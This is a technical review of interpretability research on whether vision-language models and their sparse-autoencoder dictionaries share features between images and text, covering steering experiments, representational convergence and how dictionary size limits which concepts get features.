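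Some evidence suggests that a single common component isn't the whole explanation. Many of the single-modality features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found were almost at right angles to the modality directions, whereas a cosine of 0.46 would put them only about 63° away. Each of Lee's separate dictionaries also learns its own offset, which should absorb much of any constant difference between images and text before the features are compared. But Dhimoïla's team closed the gap in five models with little loss of retrieval accuracy, so much of what separates the embeddings in those models is not needed for matching. Their method worked worst on the smaller CLIP model, where Lee's matching method improved retrieval most clearly.

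Lee's team could test this with the directions they already have by subtracting the text direction from the image direction for every well-matched pair and comparing the results. If the differences for baseball, policeman and other concepts point the same way, a few features for images and text would account for the split. If they point in unrelated ways, CLIP represents each concept differently in pictures and in words, and a dictionary that gives a concept two features is accurate.

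## Dictionary features inside open multimodal language models

Outside researchers cannot run pictures through the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, so several teams have looked for multimodal features in models with public weights. Unlike CLIP, these models pass text tokens and image tokens (vectors that each represent part of a picture) through the same layers, so a single feature can respond to both.

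### Where the dictionary sits

LLaVA and similar models have an image encoder, an adapter that converts the encoder's output to the format of word vectors, and a language model. A researcher can train a dictionary on the activations of any of these parts.

Features in the image encoder can't respond to text tokens, because the encoder receives none. But a dictionary there can still show whether the language model uses the information a feature carries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, researchers steered LLaVA's answers by changing dictionary features in CLIP's vision encoder, without modifying the model itself. The published steering of Claude 3 Sonnet used only text prompts, so this experiment adds a causal test with images. It doesn't show that LLaVA would use the same feature for the typed word, because the features come before the point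 where text enters.

At the adapter's output, the model has both image and text tokens, but each text token is still only a vocabulary entry, so the word "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the vectors their adapter gave to GPT-J were no closer to words that fit the image than random vectors were. A dictionary trained at this point could therefore miss an overlap between text and images that appears a few layers later.

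Whether images and text share a feature can vary by layer within a language model. For example, a model could have separate features for a picture of a horse and the word "horse" in layer 3 but a single feature for both in layer 18, so researchers need to specify the layer when they claim that a feature is shared.

### A text-trained dictionary on image tokens

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a model by joining CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder to the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B. They froze both and trained only a linear layer between them, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. Because Gemma was frozen, they could use Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the layers of Gemma 2 2B. Like the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet,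 these were trained on text alone.

The team ran the dictionaries on each picture's 256 image tokens and took three measurements at every layer, including the reconstruction error, averaged over those tokens, and the share of the dictionary's features that were active. A text-trained dictionary may need many features to represent unfamiliar activations and still reconstruct them badly.

The third measurement tested whether the features' meanings in text carried over to pictures. The team took the three features that fired most strongly on a picture and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions, which came from text, strongly matched something in the picture. Beforehand, they removed every feature that fired on more than 5% of the pictures or on more than 0.5% of the text used to write the descriptions. This controls for features that fire on any image much better than the single picture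 of Taylor Swift did in the Claude study.

Reconstruction error and the share of active features fell in the middle-to-late layers, while the rate of matching descriptions rose steeply. All three measurements converged at around layer 18 of 26. Before that, the image tokens activated few features whose text meaning fitted the picture. For comparison, the team ran a text description of each picture, based on the answer from the training example, through the same dictionaries.

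This supports the Claude result in an open model and gives clearer evidence that text and image representations overlap in the language model itself. Sonnet may have learned to represent pictures along text directions during its image training. Gemma could not do this, so every feature that fired got its direction from text. But the adapter learned from captions, so the overlap may not have existed before the team connected the two networks.

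Gemma Scope was trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but the experiment used the instruction-following version, so Venhoff and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the dictionaries as perfectly aligned with the frozen model. The text comparison has the same mismatch, so it helps show how much the mismatch matters. The matching test is also lenient, since one good description in three is enough. Pairing the descriptions with the wrong pictures would have shown how often GPT-4o finds a match by chance. Schwettmann's team ran a similar check on the word lists of GPT-J's neurons.

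The combined model is only moderately good at interpreting images. It answered 39.6% of the questions in GQA, a test about the contents of photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA 1.5, whose training also adjusted the language model. The features at layer 18 may describe what Gemma receives well but still omit much of what CLIP's encoder extracted from the image.

Layer 18 is also much later than the layers where Schwettmann's team found most of their neurons (5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28). Both results could be true if a few neurons start adding word meanings early, while the activation vector as a whole comes to resemble text only after many layers have added to it.

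### Does the model still use the image tokens by then?

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, studied a version of LLaVA-NeXT that joins CLIP to Vicuna 7B, a chat model. Unlike Gemma in Venhoff's experiment, its language model was trained further on images. The team set the activations of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time and had a language model rate how coherent the resulting descriptions were. Doing this in the early layers ruined the descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 had a negligible effect, which suggests that the text tokens had already received the image information they needed.

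A coherence rating doesn't show whether a description is right, because a model that has lost the information in a picture can still write a fluent sentence about another scene. A steering experiment gives better support. The team averaged the activations for pictures of one ImageNet category, subtracted the average for another and added the difference to every image token. When the model was shown a photograph of hay bales on a farm, steering towards "pizza" made it describe a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. Steering of the same strength had less effect in deeper layers, and the ratings in this experiment did measure content.

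If the same holds for Venhoff's model, the features that match a picture so well at layer 18 may fire on tokens that the model barely uses by then. The overlap would be real but would have little effect on the answer. This is only a possibility, because the two models differ in their language model and training. One could test it by switching off the matching features at the image tokens in layer 18 and asking the model about the picture.

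Rajaram and colleagues also tried to steer with directions derived from text. They took the difference between the vectors for two category names, using either the vectors that the model uses to score output words or its hidden activations when it read the names. Neither method did better than random vectors. This is the clearest negative result in the open models, because it means that adding a text direction for "pizza" to the image tokens does not make the model respond as if the image showed a pizza. However, both methods give only rough estimates of a text direction. A category name read on its own may activate little of the concept, and a feature from a text-trained dictionary might work better.

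The same team trained dictionaries on text and image tokens together, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Each had about 32,000 features, only five of them active on average, and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens of captioned images. Replacing the image tokens' activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions only slightly reduced accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures, but replacing the activations at every position reduced it nearly to the level of guessing. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the difference between the training captions and the multiple-choice test questions.

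For each of 250 sampled features and neurons, raters wrote one interpretation of the text that activated it and another of the images, then judged whether the two matched. The share of units with matching interpretations rose from layer to layer for both features and neurons, although the team describes the representations of the two modalities as "quite disjoint". Because the 250 units were spread over five layers, the share for any one layer could be off by 15 percentage points or more. The raters also found the neurons almost as interpretable as the features, so a dictionary is not always necessary for finding interpretable units.

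*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) offers a simpler comparison for LLaVA 1.5. It lists the 1% of dictionary features that respond most to pictures of an ImageNet category and the 1% that respond most to text about it. For most of the categories examined, the two lists overlap. Two random lists would share only about 1% of their entries, but features that fire on nearly everything would appear in both lists for every category. Comparing pictures of one category with text about another would show whether the overlap comes from these features or from features specific to the category. The paper presents the result as preliminary.

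### Naming features by the pictures that activate them

Templeton's team named features from text and then tried them on photographs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, named them from pictures instead. They trained a dictionary of 131,072 features, with 256 active at a time, on layer 25 of a LLaVA-NeXT model with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, using examples that contained both pictures and text. For each of 5,000 features, they found the five pictures out of about 46,700 that activated it most. They then covered everything except the responsible patches and had a larger model, LLaVA-OneVision 72B, describe what the visible parts had in common.

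To check the descriptions, the researchers used separate software to mark the described thing in each picture, then compared the marked area with the patches that activated the feature. The overlap, measured as the area in both regions divided by the area in either, averaged 0.20, against 0.005 for random pictures. Human experts accepted 75% of a small sample of descriptions, and GPT-4o accepted 89% of a larger one. These figures show that the features have recognisable meanings in pictures, but they do not show whether text activates the same features.

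One feature does connect images and text. It fires on pictures of people eating and on the word "hungry" written in a picture. When Zhang and colleagues set it to a high value and typed "Tell me a story about Alice and Bob", the model wrote about a greedy character who wanted as much money as possible. The feature got its meaning from pictures, yet it changed a story prompted by text alone. The Claude study has no evidence of this kind. The feature's response to "hungry" is less useful as evidence, because the word appeared in an image and not as a text token.

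It is one chosen example, however, and steering mostly failed in a broader test. The team took 100 object features, showed the model a plain white picture, asked what it saw and set one feature at a time to a high value. The answer changed for only 11 features. The late layer doesn't fully explain this, since the researchers steered at every position, including the words of the question. Perhaps many object features at layer 25 describe what a patch contains but contribute little to what the model writes.

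Their best-known application has a similar weakness. LLaVA was shown a map without Bolivia and answered "yes" to a question about the country. Increasing the activation of a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs made the answer more cautious, as did doing the same for the word "Los" on traffic signs. The team attributes this to the features turning the model's attention to the writing in the picture. But neither word has anything to do with the map, and a large push in any unrelated direction might have had the same effect. Steering with random features would have tested that possibility.

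Pictures also activate many features for colours, shapes and patterns. In a joyful scene, the feature for happiness ranked only 78th by activation, so someone who read only the first ten features would have concluded that the model detected textures but not joy. The raw list for the Golden Gate Bridge photograph was similarly of little use before filtering.

### Models that learn from pictures and text together

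All the models discussed so far began as text models, and researchers added image input later. Chameleon, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024, instead turns a picture into a sequence of tokens and processes them like words, a design called early fusion. If features that respond to both text and images arise most easily when a model learns from both at once, Chameleon should be a good place to find them.

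In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a dictionary trained on text with one trained on documents that mix text and pictures. They did this for Chameleon, its variant Anole, and a LLaVA-NeXT built on Mistral 7B. The table shows the average number of active features.

| Model | Text-trained dictionary | Dictionary trained on text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
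| Chameleon 7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole 7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

In Chameleon, the text-trained dictionary failed completely. It described an activation with tens of thousands of features instead of a few dozen, and its reconstructions did worse than setting all the activations to zero. Lou and colleagues suspect the cause is the many image tokens, which the dictionary was not trained on. A component common to all image tokens could cause this failure.

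The comparison doesn't establish that early fusion keeps pictures and words apart, because the text-trained dictionary may have been a poor one. The mixed dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT also did better on text-only tasks, and even in Mistral 7B, where its reconstruction loss was about half that of the text-trained dictionary. Mistral 7B cannot process images, so modality can't explain that gap. Each dictionary had learned from only 100,000 documents, and the kind of text probably mattered too. In Anole, the text-trained dictionary used a normal number of features and still did worse than zeros, so a normal count doesn't prove that a dictionary fits.

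A dictionary trained on text did almost equally well whether its training activations came from LLaVA-NeXT or from Mistral. Learning to process images therefore seems to have left LLaVA-NeXT's text representations largely unchanged, so it is reasonable to expect text features to survive in similar models.

The team also used the features to choose training data. They scored each feature by how similar the model's activations were for the text tokens and the image tokens that activated it most, then kept the examples that activated high-scoring features. Trained on the best 20% of a dataset, LLaVA-NeXT reached 108% of its benchmark score with the full set. Choosing examples by the number of active features also generally beat choosing at random, so an example's usefulness does not depend only on whether its features respond to both modalities.

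Chameleon and Anole are closely related, so the test covers essentially one early-fusion design, which is old by 2026 standards. A July 2026 study examined the more recent Qwen2.5-VL, but that model still uses an image encoder with an adapter. The open InternVL models would be a better test because they have moved towards learning from both modalities in pretraining.

### Sharing that was found and sharing that was imposed

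A feature can respond to both a picture and a word because the model represents them alike, or because the dictionary's training rewarded features that respond to both. Venhoff's dictionaries were trained without images, so their training had no such reward. A dictionary trained on both modalities can merge two separate directions into one feature even without such a reward. Some recent methods use a loss that rewards sharing features across modalities, or something that may encourage it.

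Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, add a loss for images only. They worked on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Their method first divides a picture into regions, using the attention between patches and their distance from each other. Let $s_j^g$ be the strength of feature $j$ in region $g$, $G$ the number of regions and $N$ the number of features. The added loss is

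$$\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}s_j^g\Big)^2+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j^g$$

The first term penalizes a feature for being active in several regions, so a feature for a park bench should stop firing on the grass. The second keeps the number of active features per region small. Neither term uses text, so any gain in agreement between pictures and words would be a side effect.

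As a control, the team trained a standard dictionary on the same model. For each feature, a language model then summarised the picture regions and the text that activated it, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. The table gives the share of features with both summaries, the share of those whose summaries agree, and the product of the two, which is the share of all interpretable features that mean the same thing in pictures and text.

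| Layer | Standard: both (%) | Standard: of these, consistent (%) | Standard: product (%) | Structured: both (%) | Structured: of these, consistent (%) | Structured: product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 | 29.4 | 22.7 | 72.1 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 32.7 | 25.2 | 48.2 | 36.6 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 | 32.2 | 21.9 | 40.4 | 34.8 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 54.9 | 31.9 | 17.5 |

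As Liao and colleagues emphasise, the structured dictionary has a higher rate of consistency at every layer. But it also makes many features image-only, so at three of the four layers a smaller share of its features has one meaning across both modalities. The loss makes the remaining multimodal features cleaner without producing more of them. Part of the gain in how well features fit whole regions is also to be expected, because the team measured it with the same kind of regions they used in training.

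The standard dictionary's figures suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of its features in Qwen2.5-VL are multimodal, a share the Claude study does not estimate. This estimate is generous, because any consistency score above zero counted as agreement. It would also help to know how often the judge finds agreement between the picture summary of one feature and the text summary of another. Some features respond to both modalities for unrelated reasons, such as one in the structured dictionary that fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire".

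The shares do not rise with depth, whereas Rajaram's raters found more multimodal units in later layers and Venhoff's team found a steep increase. Qwen2.5-VL was trained more thoroughly on images than Venhoff's model, which might make the overlap appear by layer 5. The judging methods also differ, which may explain part of the disagreement.

In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) impose sharing outright. They connect two frozen networks, DINOv2, an image encoder that is not trained on captions, and Vicuna 7B. Both feed into one sparse encoder with a single list of features. A learned nonlinear mapping, called the bridge, adapts the image codes, and the training then aligns the result with the codes for captions. Let $r_{mn}$ be the correlation, across pairs of pictures and captions, between feature $m$ on the adapted picture and feature $n$ on the caption. For a sample of $q$ features,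 part of the loss is

$$a\,\frac{\sum_{m}(r_{mm}-1)^2}{q}+b\,\frac{\sum_{m\neq n}r_{mn}^2}{q^2}$$

with fixed weights $a$ and $b$. This part is smallest when each feature responds to a picture exactly as it does to the caption and no two different features go together. Other terms reward matching pairs as wholes and matching response patterns. After such training, the fact that a feature fires for both a surfer and a sentence about surfing is the intended outcome and no discovery about DINOv2 or Vicuna. VL-SAE, an earlier method that Shen and colleagues cite, also studies concepts in a shared sparse space, and the same question applies to it.

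*SAVERA* tests whether the construction is useful. Removing the shared encoder lowered its score for captions of everyday photographs from 0.562 to 0.538 and raised the share of captions that mention an object not in the picture from 9.1% to 12.2%. The main ablations leave the feature-by-feature loss in place, so they don't show how many features would have matched without it. One could find out by leaving some concepts, such as all animals, out of the aligned pairs and checking whether their features match anyway.

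The results of mapping one network to the other hint at how much they already shared. In a version of *SAVERA* without the final fusion step, a linear mapping gave a caption score of 0.322, one restricted to preserving geometry gave 0.397, and a learned nonlinear one gave 0.501. The partial success of the first two fits Merullo's finding that a linear layer can carry a good deal of information from an image encoder to GPT-J. The nonlinear mapping scored highest, but adapting the image codes to resemble captions discarded some of what captions rarely mention. Simple tests recovered spatial relations with 76.1% accuracy from the original image codes and 65.5% from the adapted ones, and objects with 66.6% and 59.8%. *SAVERA* therefore passes the original image codes to the language model as well.

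## How much depends on model size, training and the measuring tool

The cases so far differ in several ways. CLIP's neurons are in an image encoder that learned from captions. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from a dictionary with 34 million entries for a commercial language model. The matching features at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B come from a much smaller model that had never processed an image. If one of these models seems to have more multimodal features than another, the reason could be its size, its training or the tool the researchers used. To find out which, a comparison has to change one of these factors and keep the other two fixed, and few published comparisons do.

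### Which CLIP neurons recur

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in all four CLIP models they surveyed, and a similar share of region neurons in each. If that share is roughly constant, a larger model has more region neurons mainly because its layer has more neurons, so their number is a poor measure of how abstract the model is.

Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every model. Every model also had an Australia neuron, but some had none for the United Kingdom, which a Europe neuron seemed to cover instead. Some models had several neurons for parts of Africa and others had one for the whole continent. Goh and colleagues don't think frequency in the training data fully explains these differences. They suggest that a neuron is less certain to form for a subject that fits into a larger group, as the United Kingdom fits into Europe, than for one like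 Australia, which is both a country and a continent.

Chance therefore complicates any comparison of sizes. Suppose a neuron forms in each training run with probability $p$, whatever the model's size. It then appears in all four models with probability $p^4$, which is 41% for $p=0.8$ and 6% for $p=0.5$. Even the Trump neuron might form in only 80% of training runs. If one small model lacks a UK neuron and one large model has it, the difference may be due to chance. Researchers would need several training runs at each size to find out.

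### Shared features across languages

The clearest published comparison of model sizes is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), and it concerns languages, not images. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which dictionary features became active anywhere in each version. If $A$ is the set of features active on a paragraph and $B$ the set active on its translation, the overlap is

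$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For example, if each version activates 100 features and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. If they share 25, it is 25/175, or 14%. The researchers also computed the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages to control for features that fire on almost any text.

The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In both models the overlap was highest in the middle layers. The difference between the models was especially clear for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, pairs that use different scripts.

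A model can only share a feature between "small" and its Chinese equivalent after it has learned that the two words play the same role, and a more capable model may learn this for more words. A small model has less room, so it would benefit more from using one feature for several languages, but it may not have learned enough of these equivalences to do so. Similar spellings could give even a small model some overlap between languages that share an alphabet.

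The comparison covers only two models, so it can't establish a trend. Each model needs its own dictionary, and a better dictionary for Haiku could account for part of the gap. It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to images. A translation keeps nearly all the content of a paragraph, but a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, so the highest possible overlap is lower for images and captions. Images also usually reach a language model through a separate encoder, whose size and training matter too.

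Nobody seems to have published a count of features that respond to both text and images across models that differ only in size. The closest results are indirect. Lee and colleagues found similar distances between image and text directions in smaller and larger versions of four CLIP-style models, which suggests that size matters little in those models. Tarng and colleagues found features for drawings written as code in several Claude models, but gave no counts to compare.

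### Whether vision and language models grow more alike

A larger body of work compares separate networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way as they grow. They tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image $i$, they listed the $k=10$ most similar images according to a vision model, and for its caption the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of entries that the two lists have in common,

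$$s_i=\frac{|N^{a}_k(i)\cap N^{b}_k(i)|}{k}$$

averaged over all images. Two unrelated models would score about $k/n$, here 0.01, and two models with identical neighbours would score 1. Stronger language models scored higher.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size can raise similarity scores even when two networks have nothing in common. One reason is network width. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common score, compares the similarities among all inputs at once. For unrelated networks, CKA rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the models they tested.

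The other reason is depth. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. The more pairs of layers there are, the better the best match will be by luck alone. For $M$ pairs, the expected best score of two unrelated models is at most

$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures its spread and $C$ is a constant. This grows slowly. Going from a language model with 32 layers to one with 80, each paired with a vision model with 24, raises $M$ from 768 to 1,920 and the square root by only 7%.

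To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that larger networks come to agree on which inputs are similar, but not on how far apart inputs are.

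In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is very fine-grained. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. If the collection contains only a few cars, a car's neighbours will be cars in both models. In a collection of millions, its neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle in the vision model, and captions about the same make in the language model. When the team enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between images and text for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same modality kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the list of neighbours always covered 1% of the collection, the agreement between images and text also remained stable.

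Vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on finer distinctions. The effect of model size follows the same pattern. When the comparison used the ten nearest neighbours among a million images, stronger language models no longer had a clear advantage, but the advantage returned when the neighbour list covered 1% of the collection.

In a further test on ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues compared how pairs of models rank the distances between pictures or between descriptions of the pictures. Across all pictures, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51–58% as much as two vision models did, but within single categories they agreed 77–85% as much. Rankings within a category should reflect the finest details, so this result fits less neatly with the account that the two kinds of model agree on categories and disagree on details.

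Koepke and colleagues also tested the size trend on 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones. That line predicted the newer models' alignment with vision less accurately than their own average did. The trend partly continued on two measures of plain language modelling. Whether stronger language models align better with vision therefore depends partly on how one measures strength.

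The captions matter as well. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions. With the Wikipedia pairs, alignment correlated only moderately (0.46) with the models' results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was stronger (0.66) with DOCCI, a collection of careful human descriptions. Shortening the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length hardly weakened it (0.59), so the Wikipedia captions probably gave a weaker correlation because they are noisy, not because they are short. With DOCCI, the correlation was 0.73 for science questions and not significant for mathematics problems. These results restore the trend for newer models, but the team again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so the finding concerns the broad agreement that Koepke and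 colleagues also accept.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear mapping fully aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this misalignment to the data, so they expect it to persist at any scale. They also report that multimodal models built from better-aligned parts fail less often. Merullo's linear layer between an image encoder and GPT-J is compatible with incomplete alignment, because a linear mapping can carry much of the information without aligning everything.

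Much of the disagreement comes from the word "converge". *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers judge convergence by criteria of different strength, and it orders those criteria from weak to strong. The hypothesis claims full agreement, which is near the top of the ordering, while overlap of neighbours is near the bottom. Two networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but they can also share neighbours when their geometry is quite different. A rising overlap therefore supports a weak form of the hypothesis and leaves the strong one open.

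None of these studies counts shared features, and even perfect agreement between two networks would not produce any. If a language model's activations were an exact rotation of a vision model's, every list of neighbours would match, but an adapter would still have to learn the rotation before a picture of a horse could activate the language model's horse feature. The evidence on convergence therefore mainly helps show how hard that learning is. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions contained most of the agreement on the Wikipedia pairs, while the language models have 1,536 to 5,120. An adapter would then have to match only a small part of the space, but the finding also suggests that a dictionary trained on text could miss much of what a picture adds to the activations.

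### Training objective, pairs and languages

Multimodal neurons may not depend on CLIP's training objective, which was to match images with captions. Goh and colleagues examined an early version trained to write captions word by word, and thought its features looked "pretty similar". This is weak evidence because they gave no count, but it agrees with later work on dictionaries, where AIMv2, another model that learns by prediction, showed the same modality split as CLIP.

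What the training text is about can matter more than the size of the model. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) tests a text JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a model that learns to predict the representation of one view of an input from another, instead of predicting the input itself. It had 109 million parameters and learned from the texts that accompany 940 million web images, without the images. Its alignment with vision models reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times as large, and 0.124 for CLIP's text encoder. The text JEPA also aligned better than the language models with other image encoders, such as one of CLIP's (0.230 against 0.210).

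A small model may have learned so much from texts that accompany images because those texts are mostly about visible things. If so, a language model's size partly substitutes for suitable data, since a model trained on most of the web has also been trained on many descriptions of scenes. But the comparison changes the training objective as well as the data. Training an ordinary language model on the same 940 million texts would show how much each contributes.

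CLIP's low score is surprising because it had the images too. Herbst and colleagues found something similar when they paired encoders trained only on images with models trained only on text. On COCO and DOCCI, these pairs reached an overlap above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained on both modalities, scored higher than the pairs. Pairs of models for the same modality reached about 0.5.

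These results don't show that training on pairs is useless, for two reasons. First, CLIP is trained to match each image with its own caption, while the overlap measures whether the image's neighbours match the caption's neighbours. A model can be good at the first and mediocre at the second. Second, the text models in the model pairs that beat CLIP were large and recent, whereas CLIP's text encoder is small and accepts only 77 tokens. Herbst and colleagues had to cut longer descriptions into pieces for CLIP and average the results. The length limit can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP also scored lower on short captions.

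The image-text pairs used to train a model may affect how it reads words in images more than its size does. When Westerhoff and colleagues tested CLIP-type models on images containing misleading words, the choice of training pairs made a clear difference to the results, but the number of parameters did not.

Despite its English training data, CLIP learned the meaning of some foreign words in the Latin alphabet, such as the Indonesian "Selamat", but apparently of none in other scripts. Goh and colleagues left open whether the data contained more foreign text in the Latin alphabet than in other scripts, or whether a network that has already learned the letters can learn another language from few examples. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature did respond to other scripts, but Claude received the words as text tokens and didn't have to learn to read their shapes. One could test the two explanations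 for CLIP by adding the same small number of captioned images with Indonesian and Greek signs to the training data and comparing what the network learns from each.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a controlled experiment of this sort on text. Researchers trained language models on different mixtures of English and other languages, then looked for shared features using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Shared features for the same content in different languages formed even when no language dominated the mixture. The researchers attribute the sharing to the architecture, but they would have to vary the architecture too to show that. Varying the mixture shows only that a dominant language isn't necessary. An equivalent experiment with text and images would train models on different proportions of the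 two and count the shared features in each model.

### Why a dictionary can miss a concept that the model has

Relying on a dictionary alone can lead researchers to underestimate what a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary.

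To look for a pattern, the team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They gave Sonnet a phrase containing the concept, took the five features that were most active on the last token, and had Sonnet explain what each feature responds to. A person then judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. The team also counted how often each concept's name appeared in text like that used to train the dictionaries.

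Frequent concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones seldom did. For each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own feature was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

When the team multiplied the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The table applies the rule, using numbers of live features calculated from the published shares of dead ones.

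| Dictionary entries | Live features | A concept has about an even chance at one mention in | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens | 970 |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens | 370 |
| 33,554,432 | 12 million | 12 million tokens | 85 |

The exact frequencies are a little lower than these. Suppose a minor bridge is mentioned once in five million tokens. That is a fifth of the frequency the smallest dictionary needs and about half of what the middle one needs, so both will probably lack a feature for it. It is more than twice what the largest dictionary needs, so that one will probably have a feature for it. If researchers used the smallest dictionary on a large model and the largest on a small model, they could easily report that only the small model has a feature for the bridge, even if both models represent it equally well.

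This error is especially likely with open models, because their dictionaries are often small. Rajaram and colleagues used about 32,000 features. If the rule held there, a concept would need about one mention in 32,000 tokens to get its own feature, and almost no landmark is mentioned that often. The rule may not hold exactly, because their dictionaries were trained on captioned images and allowed very few features to be active at once. But a search for a Golden Gate Bridge feature in a dictionary that small would probably fail, even if the model knew about the bridge.

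The reconstruction can also contain information that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note, for example, that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A photograph of the minor bridge could likewise activate features for bridges and for its region, and someone looking for a single feature for that bridge would count it as a failure of the model.

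Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the threshold depends on how often a concept appears in the model's training data or in the dictionary's, because Sonnet and the dictionaries learned from similar text. It is therefore unclear which frequency matters for images. A dictionary trained on text alone will lack features for things that people photograph often but seldom write about. Training on both modalities would help, but it would make each word rarer in the training data. If only a tenth of the tokens are text, a name that occurs once in five million text tokens occurs once in 50 million training tokens. That is too rare even for the largest dictionary, unless images of the thing activate the same feature often enough.

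A very large dictionary can cause the opposite mistake. The single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower features in the largest. By Lee and colleagues' reasoning, a large dictionary also has more room to split a concept into an image feature and a text feature. The share of multimodal features could therefore fall as the dictionary grows, even though the model is the same.

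Larger dictionaries take more resources to build. If a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of features. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live features. In the largest dictionary, 35% of features were live. At that rate, a billion live features would require almost three billion entries, and the share of dead features had risen with each increase in size.

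### A test that would separate size, training and tool

A clean test of model size would train models that accept text and images on the same data in the same order, at perhaps four sizes. Three training runs per size would show how much the results vary by chance, which was impossible to judge for the UK neuron. The image encoder could limit the result, so it should be the same size in all of these models. A second set of models could then vary the encoder while keeping the language model fixed.

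Dictionaries of the same size would usually reconstruct a larger model less well, because it represents more and needs more features. Matching the reconstruction error instead would give the larger models lower frequency thresholds. It is better to train dictionaries of three sizes for each model and report the result against the number of live features, along with the reconstruction error for text and images separately. With 12 models, that makes 36 dictionaries per layer. At least one set should be trained on text alone, so that it cannot merge separate text and image directions. Several layers are necessary because the best layer may shift with model size. Herbst and colleagues found that the final layers never gave the best match between vision and language models.

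The researchers should choose the concepts before looking at any features. They could count how often each concept occurs in the training text and in the training images, and draw 400 from several frequency bands. If the smallest dictionary has a million live features, the threshold is one occurrence in a million tokens. Concepts that occur at least once in 100,000 tokens are at least ten times as frequent as that, so few of them should be missing because the dictionary is too small. Testing a smaller group of rarer concepts would show whether the frequency rule holds for images too.

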